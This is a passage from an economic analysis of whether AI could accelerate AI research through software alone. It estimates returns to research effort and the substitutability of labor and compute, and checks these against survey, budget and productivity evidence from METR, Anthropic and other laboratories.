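Correcting another possible error in the OpenAI calculation would lower r. The company's compute figure is based on its spending, but a dollar may have bought more computing each year. If the price of computing fell by 26% a year, which matches the survey's twentyfold fall over a decade, compute grew faster than spending. Research effort would then have grown at a rate of 1.35, and r would be about 0.8.

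For output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate, so they had to assume that software improved at a constant pace. They consider the evidence for this weak and suspect that progress may have accelerated with reasoning models. Even a mild acceleration would raise the estimate of r. If the growth rate of efficiency was rising by 10% a year and λ is 0.6, the OpenAI figures imply an r of 1.12 instead of 0.96.

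The average may also be wrong if developers' choice of compute depends on how good their methods are, as Whitfill (2025) warns in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Any resulting error in g_A carries over to r in the same proportion.

The next table shows r for several combinations of growth rates. Its columns use three values for the yearly gain in efficiency: 2.1-fold, as calculated by Gundlach and colleagues; threefold, from Ho and Whitfill's calculation; and tenfold, Anson Ho's best guess.

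| Yearly growth in research effort | r if efficiency grows 2.1-fold | r if efficiency grows 3-fold | r if efficiency grows 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.07 | 1.58 | 3.32 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.81 | 1.20 | 2.51 |
| 3-fold | 0.68 | 1.00 | 2.10 |
| 3.5-fold | 0.59 | 0.88 | 1.84 |
| 4-fold | 0.54 | 0.79 | 1.66 |

In the middle column, an analyst would expect software-only acceleration if effort grew 2.5-fold a year, but not if it grew 3.5-fold. The difference between those two rates is smaller than the uncertainty about how much outside research to count. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, however, r is above 1 for every rate of input growth in the table. Better measurements of algorithmic progress would therefore improve estimates of r for language models more than a more sophisticated statistical method would.

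All these estimates come from periods in which computing power was growing quickly. Epoch AI observes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, possibly because better hardware let researchers explore more complex algorithms. Software-only acceleration would not have that help. If labor and compute combine in a Cobb-Douglas function and compute has a weight of two thirds, only a third of r counts towards the threshold. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this puts all of their estimates below 1.

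## Whether more research labor helps when compute is fixed

Ho and Whitfill find that all their estimates fall below 1 when compute is fixed, but this result depends on a Cobb-Douglas function, in which the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, σ, is exactly 1. A higher σ would return the threshold for software-only acceleration to r = 1, while a lower σ would cap research effort. Evidence about σ comes from researchers who imagined having far more labor, and from what laboratories bought as chips got cheaper.

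### Nine hundred times the labor

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each person at the company, increasing labor 900-fold. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on additional chips.

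The researchers guessed that AI would progress roughly 2 to 20 times as fast. The table converts each answer to an average labor elasticity, the exponent e for which 900^e equals the speed-up.

| Researcher | Normal progress and the time it would take | Speed-up | Average labor elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5 to 3 | 0.06 to 0.16 |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 | 0.18 |
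| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 2.5 to 10 | 0.13 to 0.34 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3 to 10 | 0.16 to 0.34 |

The overall range of 2 to 20 gives elasticities of 0.10 to 0.44. The halving questions gave 0.42 or 0.51 on the simplest reading, near or above the top of that range. The difference is consistent with labor losing value as it outgrows the supply of chips, but the two groups answered very different questions.

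These elasticities describe AI progress as a whole, but part of that progress comes from larger training runs, which more labor would not speed up. If algorithms normally provide half of all progress and training compute grows as usual, algorithms must improve 3 times as fast for overall progress to double, and 39 times as fast for it to speed up 20-fold. Under these assumptions, the labor elasticity of algorithmic progress alone would be 0.16 to 0.54.

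Most of the five named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. Another saw room for improvement almost everywhere, from model architecture to the choice of training data, but thought each change would need testing on chips.

Coding time usually limits small experiments more than compute does, so a company with 900 times the labor could run many more of them on the same compute. But some methods work only at large scale. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 but might not improve GPT-2.

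The argument for larger gains was that companies waste much of their compute. An experiment can run without errors and still answer the wrong question, and one researcher thought that avoiding such mistakes would save a lot of compute. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, so choosing experiments better would bring disproportionate gains. AI researchers could also stop unpromising runs early, or work on things that need little compute, such as fine-tuning and the software that lets a model use tools.

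The researchers disagreed widely about the size of these gains. Researcher 1 estimated that running experiments at smaller scales would speed up experimental work by 5%, while Researcher 3 estimated a tenfold speedup. Researcher 3 also expected better allocation of staff and chips to make whole projects 10 to 100 times as fast, but Researcher 4 thought allocation hardly mattered.

Some researchers' estimates of separate gains are hard to reconcile with their overall guesses. Researcher 3's four gains (fewer bugs, better design, smaller experiments and better allocation) multiply to between 400 and 20,000, far above the overall guess of 20. Researcher 5's multiply to about 1.5 at most, yet that researcher expected progress to be 3 to 10 times as fast. Overlap between the gains could help explain the first discrepancy, and faster coding or better ideas could help explain the second. But the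 overall guesses are probably intuitions rather than calculations.

Five people is also a very small sample. The interviewers found them through their own professional networks and think the participants' views best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The interview script included a question about which bottlenecks would stop a project from going even faster, which invites people to think of one, followed by several suggested ways around a shortage of compute. It's unclear which prompt had more influence.

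### What laboratories bought as chips got cheaper

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from laboratories' purchases. Their method assumes that a laboratory chooses the cheapest combination of compute K and labor L for the research it wants to do. It will then adjust the combination until the last dollar spent on each input buys the same amount of research. For the research function introduced earlier, this condition becomes

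ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r, in this equation only, is the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. At σ = 2, the laboratory uses 100 times as much compute per employee, so compute takes a growing share of the budget. At σ = 1 it uses ten times as much and the shares stay the same. At σ = 0.5 it uses only 3.2 times as much, and compute's share falls.

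Whitfill and Wu applied this to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline, research depends on the amount of compute. In their alternative, it depends on how many experiments a laboratory has the compute to run at close to the size of the largest training runs. The table shows their estimates of σ and, where they calculated them, standard errors that allow for uncertainty in the data.

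| Data or method | σ, baseline | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

σ cannot be negative in the model, but the main estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The baseline estimate implies that labor can readily replace compute, while the other estimate implies that extra researchers add almost nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.

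The same purchases can support both conclusions. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a laboratory with a constant staff uses 100 times as much of it for research. In the baseline, σ is 2. But suppose the largest training run has also grown 100-fold. A frontier-sized experiment now costs ten times as much relative to wages, and the laboratory runs as many per employee as before. It has not replaced expensive experiments with cheaper labor, so σ is 0.

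Whitfill and Wu note that if the baseline were correct, controlling for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate. The estimate changed a great deal, which counts against the baseline. However, the alternative has a serious data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

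This assumption puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, which helps explain why it fits so well (an R² of 0.98). With training compute held constant, only headcount can vary, so the estimate of σ measures how much headcount falls when wages rise relative to compute prices. Headcount barely responded, but this may be because a young company hires as fast as it can regardless of relative prices, which is unrelated to how research works.

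A constant error in the one-third figure would not bias the estimates, because each company has its own constant in the regression, but a ratio that changed over time would bias both. The right level is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

The baseline is also less secure than its main estimate suggests. σ drops below 1 with different compute prices, and both this estimate and the one for 2020 onwards are within two standard errors of 1. Laboratories may also have bought more compute because they learned how to use it. If the discovery of scaling laws made each chip more valuable to researchers, compute per employee would have risen even at constant prices, and the increase would appear in the regression as substitution. Cunningham and colleagues call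 the findings inconclusive, which seems right.

### What budgets reveal about labor's value

A laboratory's budget gives evidence about the labor elasticity, even without a history of prices. If the laboratory minimises its costs, labor's share of spending equals the elasticity of research effort to labor. The same rule supplied the weights for estimating r. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even if a laboratory is mistaken about the best combination of labor and compute, its spending shares still reflect what it believes. Budgets are therefore another kind of expert judgment, made by people with billions of dollars at stake.

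Epoch AI compiled spending for three companies from press reports and stock-market filings. The last column is calculated from its figures.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Staff | Staff as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.9 billion, including other costs | 41% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 25% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 28% |

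The staff figures cover whole companies, including salespeople and managers, so they overstate spending on researchers. The compute figures include final training runs, but these are the smaller part (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Subtracting 10% of compute to exclude final runs raises labor's share by only two or three percentage points.

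Multiplying the budget shares by λ, the parallel-work exponent, gives the labor elasticity. With shares of 25% to 41% and λ between 0.5 and 1, the elasticity is between 0.13 and 0.41. The interviews gave almost the same range, although they concerned a 900-fold change in labor, while the budget estimates apply to small changes.

Labor's share may have fallen since then. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). That is about $40 billion a year, compared with $6.8 billion for compute in all of 2025. If research still accounted for 60% of compute spending and staff costs had tripled, labor's share would have dropped from 41% to about 27%.

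The shares are harder to interpret for two reasons. If a laboratory can't buy all the chips it wants, compute's share of its budget understates compute's elasticity. Laboratories also now use some research compute to run AI that does researchers' work. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Spending on this compute should be counted as labor, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for any laboratory's spending on it.

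### Putting guesses and budgets into one formula

Spending shares and σ together determine what any increase in labor would achieve. If labor rises by a factor of m while compute is fixed, research effort rises by a factor of

[s + (1−s) m^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here s is compute's current share of spending. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so m^ρ shrinks towards zero as labor grows, and effort can't exceed s^(1/ρ) times its current level. Tom Davidson uses this formula in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), with equal weights for labor and compute. The next table, calculated for this report, adds a version that gives compute a weight of two thirds, which is closer to actual budgets. It assumes that λ is 1, so speed is proportional to effort.

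| σ (ρ) | 900 times the labor, equal weights | Unlimited labor, equal weights | 900 times the labor, compute two thirds | Unlimited labor, compute two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (−1) | 2.0 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.71 (−0.4) | 4.8 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.83 (−0.2) | 10 | 32 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| 0.91 (−0.1) | 17 | 1,024 | 6.0 | 58 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 30 | no limit | 9.7 | no limit |

The second row uses a σ of 0.7, which is Oberfield and Raval's often-cited estimate for labor and capital in American manufacturing. In a lab with that σ and equal weights, 900 times the labor achieves most of what unlimited labor could. Labor's elasticity falls from 0.5 to 0.06 as labor grows by that factor.

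With equal weights, the interview range of 2 to 20 corresponds to σ of about 0.5 to 0.93. Research is already at its ceiling at the bottom of the range, while at the top the ceiling is more than 10,000 times the current speed and would hardly matter in practice. Researchers who all named compute as a bottleneck may therefore have had very different views about how much additional labor could speed up research.

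Other reasonable assumptions raise the implied σ. If compute has a weight of two thirds, the range becomes 0.64 to 1.15. If the weights are equal but λ is 0.6, it becomes 0.63 to 1.5, because duplicated work then limits the gains from extra labor, as does the shortage of chips. If the guesses refer to overall progress, half of it from algorithms, the range is 0.62 to 1.05. In each case, the most optimistic answer implies that labor and compute are substitutes, while the least optimistic still implies a low ceiling on the gains from adding labor.

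Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ mostly imply speedups outside the range the interviewees expected. If σ is 0, the 900-fold increase in research labor does not speed up research at all. If σ is 2.58, their baseline estimate, research becomes about 300 times as fast with equal weights on labor and compute. A λ of 0.6 and a compute weight of two thirds reduce that to about 21 times, which is close to Researcher 3's answer. The baseline is therefore compatible with only the most optimistic interview answers.

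### Can the formula be stretched this far?

Economists usually estimate σ from situations where the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two. Davidson argues that extending these estimates to increases of several orders of magnitude is unjustified. He adds that economists adopted the formula largely because its mathematics is convenient.

Davidson also expects σ to be higher in AI research than in manufacturing, because researchers can test an idea on a small model first and a washing-machine factory has no similar option. Estimates of σ also tend to rise over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to find production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise their research in weeks. Data on the number of workers are also weak evidence of the value of smarter ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight human AI researchers, whose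 median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as a company's best instead of its median employee.

Critics of the low ceilings have used thought experiments to argue that the formula has implausible consequences. In one, a laboratory has today's chips but only one researcher, Bob, who is of average ability and thinks ten times more slowly than normal. With equal weights and σ at 0.71, the formula implies that the laboratory could never work more than 5.7 times as fast as Bob does alone, however many brilliant researchers joined him. Real laboratories are obviously much faster than that. The formula also implies that if a laboratory had today's staff and only an abacus, unlimited computing power would raise its pace by no more than 5.7 times.

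Davidson replies that equal weights make sense only when both inputs are scarce. This is roughly the case for laboratories today, which pay very high salaries and still want more chips. Bob already has more chips than he can use, so extra ones would be worth almost nothing to him. The arithmetic supports this reply. If we set equal weights for a laboratory of 1,000 people today and then cut its labor by a factor of 10,000 to match Bob's, its speed falls to about 1/1,900 of today's. Restoring the staff would reverse the entire drop, and the limit of 5.7 applies only to increases beyond today's level.

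The historical version of the objection is harder to answer. The compute available for AI experiments grew roughly 100-million-fold in the 13 years after the 2012 image-recognition network AlexNet, while research labor grew perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If σ were 0.71 and the two inputs had started with equal shares of spending, compute's share would have fallen to between 1% and 2.5%, but it is well over half in the budgets above.

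Davidson finds this persuasive against the simple formula and thinks it makes a ρ below −0.2 less likely. But the argument is much weaker if research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments. That number has hardly grown, and may have fallen, because the largest training runs grew at least as fast as total compute. Laboratories would then have to buy far more compute just to run the same number of experiments. Davidson guesses that labor, adjusted for duplication and declining quality, grew about tenfold over the past decade. At σ = 0.71, a tenfold rise in labor relative to experiments would lower labor's share of the budget from 50% to 28%. Real budgets are close to that split, though the starting point of 50% is arbitrary.

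However, he doesn't think that near-frontier experiments set a hard limit, because progress did not slow as they became scarcer. But algorithmic gains that appear only at larger scales could have kept measured progress going even if research itself had slowed, which weakens his argument.

Better algorithms might also ease the compute shortage. When efficiency doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Both inputs then double, which doubles research effort whatever the value of σ, and the threshold for acceleration returns to r = 1. This holds only if experiments at a fixed level of capability remain informative. If experiments have to match the frontier model's capability, the gain cancels out, because better algorithms raise that capability too.

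In another thought experiment, aimed at the near-frontier version, a laboratory has all of OpenAI's chips, but its staff are aliens who think ten times more slowly than people, and its best researcher only matches OpenAI's median employee. If this laboratory would progress ten times more slowly than OpenAI, one might expect progress to speed up by a similar factor with staff who think ten times faster than people and are all as good as OpenAI's best. It would be a strange coincidence if the returns to better researchers ran out exactly at the level of present-day humans.

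Davidson considers the alien example the strongest argument against the near-frontier version, even though a defender of low ceilings can reply that the aliens would have more chips than they could use, whereas human researchers constantly ask for more. Even slow-thinking aliens could use extra chips, for instance to search automatically through thousands of model designs, so the defender has to claim that such a search would be worthless.

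Time could limit progress even with plenty of chips. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, a laboratory can complete only so many in a week. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 20 of them spent waiting for results. With 900 times the labor, the other 80 days almost disappear, but the project still takes about 20 days, so it is only about five times as fast. Running other projects in parallel would not shorten this one. Davidson accepts that such limits exist but doubts that they would prevent a tenfold speed-up. He knows of no other science in which adding research effort stopped being worthwhile, and he expects AI researchers to find ways to shorten experiments and learn more from each.

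Davidson's best guess is that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. He argues that the exact value matters little until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. But with equal weights on labor and compute, a thousandfold increase in labor makes research about 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if ρ is 0. A 100,000-fold increase makes it about 20 or 316 times as fast, respectively. He tentatively gives a 10% to 40% chance that, despite limits on compute, better software could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

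## Checking the estimates against AI's present effect on research

Laboratories are already using AI as additional research labor, which allows a rough test of the elasticities from surveys, interviews and budgets. If AI has doubled a company's research labor, its progress should be about 32% faster at a labor elasticity of 0.4. The test requires knowing how much labor AI has added and how much progress has sped up. Published figures often measure something else, such as how quickly a programmer finishes a task.

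### From a faster task to faster progress

A hypothetical researcher spends half of her 40-hour week writing code at a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips. AI now lets her finish each coding task in a quarter of the time.

Her output rises by less than a factor of four, because the other half of her work takes as long as before. If she kept the same mix of work, she would finish her old week's work in 25 hours, a 1.6-fold gain. But she will probably write more code now that it takes less time. In the Cobb-Douglas case, she still spends half her time coding and produces four times as much code. Her uplift, the factor by which the value of her output rises, is then two.

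If everyone at the laboratory has the same uplift, research labor doubles. Research effort also depends on experimental compute, so with equal weights on labor and compute, it rises by a factor of 1.41. Training compute grows no faster than before, so if algorithms normally provide half of all progress, AI as a whole advances 1.21 times as fast.

| Quantity | Factor |
|---|---|
| Speed on a coding task | 4 |
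| Value of one researcher's output | 2 |
| Total research effort | 1.41 |
| Speed of AI progress | 1.21 |

The last figure assumes that λ, the parallel-work exponent, is 1. At λ = 0.6, the figure would be 1.12. A high λ may be reasonable here, since one person working twice as fast duplicates less work than two people would.

### What researchers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. The medians for three differently worded questions about value in March 2026 ranged from 1.4 to 2. The median for speed was 3.

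METR had expected the answers on speed to be higher. People who use AI shift towards tasks it does quickly, and some of those tasks matter little. With AI, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken two days by hand. If she would never have built it by hand, the hours saved overstate what she gained.

Anthropic's staff have reported larger uplifts. In a poll of 130 people, the median self-reported uplift from Claude Mythos Preview was about 4, according to the system card Anthropic published with the model in April 2026. For an earlier model, the median was 2 and the mean above 3 among the heaviest users, according to a thread quoted by the forum user wunan. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that by November, staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12 from internal models.

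In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold productivity gain would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. He didn't believe the gain was that large. His low-confidence guess for the productivity multiplier was 1.55, and he thought well-informed Anthropic employees would also give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

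Self-reports may be too high for several reasons. Some people probably answer about speed when the question is about value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. METR's own employees, who know the research on how people misjudge AI's help, gave the lowest answers of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

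In May 2026, METR reviewed one of Anthropic's earlier surveys and criticised its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, an error that would make the model look less capable.

### What experiments have found

METR's randomised trial from early 2025 is the best-known reason for distrusting self-reports. METR randomly allowed or barred AI use on each task supplied by 16 open-source developers. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

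That result no longer describes current AI tools, and inexperience with AI explains part of it, but it is still useful evidence about judgment. METR knows of no other study that collected both self-reports and experimental measurements from the same people on the same measure.

Repeating the trial became difficult as AI improved. In a February 2026 update, METR reported that its newer sample was missing some of the developers and tasks that AI could help most, so the new estimate was probably a lower bound. METR mainly blamed developers' rising expectations of AI, but it had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

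A later pilot avoided the problem by giving every participant AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

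The pilot measures the gain from replacing Opus 4.6 with a better model, so it excludes whatever Opus 4.6 already contributed. It also covers only one task with a clear score, so it belongs at the top of the chain. If all coding sped up by the same factor and coding were half of research, the value of a researcher's output would rise 1.34-fold.

### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

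Records of what people produce offer another way around self-reports. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a July 2026 note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa worked out what this implies about uplift. His starting point is a Cobb-Douglas formula for a researcher's output:

output = (code)^b × (other work)^(1−b)

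Here b is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If b is 0.5 and code rises eightfold while other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

The formula assumes a fixed value for how easily code can replace other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. Kwa therefore varied this elasticity of substitution, which is separate from the σ between labor and compute, and found that the answer barely changed.

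| Substitution between code and other work | Implied speed-up in coding | Time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time on it as AI speeds it up. They can then produce eight times as much code only if the speed-up is enormous, which leaves plenty of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of the week on it, and a smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects happen to cancel almost exactly when code output rises about 7.4-fold. Researchers cannot be combining code and other work in strictly fixed proportions, because code output could then at most double.

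The estimate is much more sensitive to the share of work that is coding. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median of the shares that people he asked found reasonable. A share of 30% gives an uplift of 1.87, and 70% gives 4.29. The assumption that the amount of other work stays the same matters less. If AI increased other work 1.3-fold, the uplift would be 3.22. If researchers did 20% less of it, perhaps because they had so much AI-written code to check, the uplift would be 2.53.

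A more serious doubt is that AI may use more lines of code to do the same job, so each line may represent less work than it used to. Developers in the 2025 trial added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a rough central estimate of 1.83. Dividing by 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to 2.1. Kwa doubts that the correction should be much larger. Anthropic's code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter, and AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that rise.

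Researchers also write code they would never have bothered with before. For instance, Kwa's colleagues at METR have diagrammed a project's dependencies and redone a whole statistical analysis for one sanity check. In a version of the model where AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, the uplift is between 2.33 and 2.66, or between 1.84 and 2.08 with the correction for wordiness. If half the remaining code were worthless, the simple formula would give about 1.5, close to Greenblatt's guess.

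Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and others at METR disagree with him. The code data make an uplift of 4 from coding alone hard to defend unless coding was about two thirds of the job, but they are also consistent with an uplift of 1.5.

Kwa converts uplift into research speed with a formula from Greenblatt, in which labor has an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45. By this formula, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast. Kwa treats this as the speed of AI research and development as a whole. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, applies the same formula only to software progress, which seems to fit Greenblatt's numbers better. The formula gives a 2.14-fold speedup for a fourfold uplift, but Greenblatt expected overall progress to be only 1.75 times as fast. The two figures agree if algorithms provide about two thirds of progress. If so, an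 uplift of 2.83 makes AI progress about 1.5 times as fast.

### Has progress itself sped up?

Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that it had not seen a significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's report of the statement, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

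The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to uplift. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that the share reached 75% in April, up from 50% the previous fall. Google would be producing four times as much code as before if its engineers still wrote as much as they used to and AI added three times that amount. But the share would also be 75% if total output hadn't changed and AI had replaced three quarters of what engineers used to write.

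A real uplift could also have too small an effect to notice in an index of capabilities. If the labor elasticity is between 0.13 and 0.41, as budgets imply, an uplift of 1.5 would speed up progress by only 5% to 18%. If ideas are also getting harder to find, a laboratory needs more labor each year to keep the same pace, so AI may have prevented a slowdown.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account the following month. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts may be compatible, since AI could be a major source of progress that still follows the old trend. But faster releases are not the same as faster progress, and the October statement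 at least referred to a measured index.

Anthropic has reported a larger effect. The Mythos Preview system card described the acceleration attributable to AI as well short of a doubling. By August the company was saying publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) puts the company's private central estimate at just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that later system cards gave figures of at least 1.5 and then about 1.7.

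The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had access to internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

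Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the numbers behind this judgment. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

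Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The visible part is mainly benchmark scores, some of which are close to the maximum.

METR's measurements of public models also show rapid progress, but whether they show acceleration depends on which earlier doubling time they are compared with. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. That is 1.9 times the pace implied by the seven-month doubling time that Whitfill and colleagues used, but only 1.1 times the pace implied by the four months that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives for the original plot.

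Time horizons also grow because developers use more training compute and better training methods, so a shorter doubling time isn't by itself evidence that AI labor is contributing. Time horizons also don't cover all of research. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. If AI still can't do such work, that work may remain a bottleneck even as coding comes to require almost no effort.

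### Which labor elasticities fit

The next table shows labor elasticities calculated in the same way as for the interviews, using four figures for labor uplift and two for the speed-up at Anthropic. METR guesses that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, so a doubled pace counts as a 1.8-fold speed-up, and the 1.4 from all developers' models as 1.32.

| Labor uplift | Elasticity if AI sped up progress 1.32-fold | Elasticity if AI sped up progress 1.8-fold |
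|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess) | 0.63 | 1.34 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's central estimate) | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 4 (staff poll, March 2026) | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 12 (informal staff reports, November 2026) | 0.11 | 0.24 |

An elasticity of 1.34 is implausible, since it means 1% more labor speeds up progress by more than 1% with no extra chips. If METR is right about the doubling and its cause, average uplift over the year was therefore well above 1.55. Greenblatt made his guess early in 2026, so uplift may have grown since then. The remaining entries, from 0.11 to 0.64, cover almost the whole range from interviews and budgets, and the 0.42 and 0.51 that the AI Impacts medians imply on the simplest reading.

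The facts therefore exclude only the extreme estimates, and several corrections could change the entries. One would account for researchers already using AI in the comparison period. If their uplift was 1.3 then, as METR's respondents recalled for March 2025, a rise to 2.5 increased labor by a factor of 1.9. The elasticity for a 1.8-fold speed-up would be 0.90 instead of 0.64.

Rising difficulty works in the same direction. Suppose that λ = β = 0.6 and that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year. After a year at double speed, they are three times as efficient as they would have been, and the same research effort produces proportional gains only 52% as fast. To keep up the doubled pace, a laboratory needs enough extra effort to make discovery 3.9 times as fast at a given level of efficiency. An estimate based only on the doubling would put the elasticity at about half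 its true value.

Cotra works backward from faster progress to the labor it would require. She reasons that overall progress can double only if algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast. If labor and experimental compute have equal weights, 4 to 9 times as much labor is needed, the square of that factor. She raises the present figure to about 10 times because the easiest improvements are made first.

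She notes that this matches the informal reports of 12 surprisingly well. The agreement supports her assumptions only weakly. If labor had a weight of one third instead of one half, the same speed-up in algorithms would require 8 to 27 times the labor, even before the correction for difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues use reported uplift and find a weaker feedback. Each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raises research productivity by about 9%, less than the 15% they think a self-sustaining acceleration requires.

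A clean test is difficult mainly because compute has been rising too. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but researchers also need chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45, that growth alone would raise research effort 1.7-fold a year.

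Growth in compute can explain an acceleration only if that growth sped up, because steady growth was present in the earlier period as well. The steep rise in Anthropic's spending on compute since 2025 may reflect such a speedup, although much of that compute went to serving customers.

Tadepalli argues that we should expect such a build-up. When AI makes researchers more productive, each chip they use for experiments becomes more valuable, so the company has good reason to buy more. He estimates that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

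If, for example, labor and experimental compute both rise 2.5-fold above their old trends, labor accounts for 55% of the combined effect in logarithms under Greenblatt's exponents. Taking 55% of METR's 80% leaves 44%, so AI labor would account for only a 1.44-fold speed-up when the pace doubles. At an uplift of 2.5, the labor elasticity falls from 0.64 to 0.40. This elasticity holds compute fixed, so it excludes the effect of the added chips, although one could still say that AI caused the whole increase because the company bought them in response to it.

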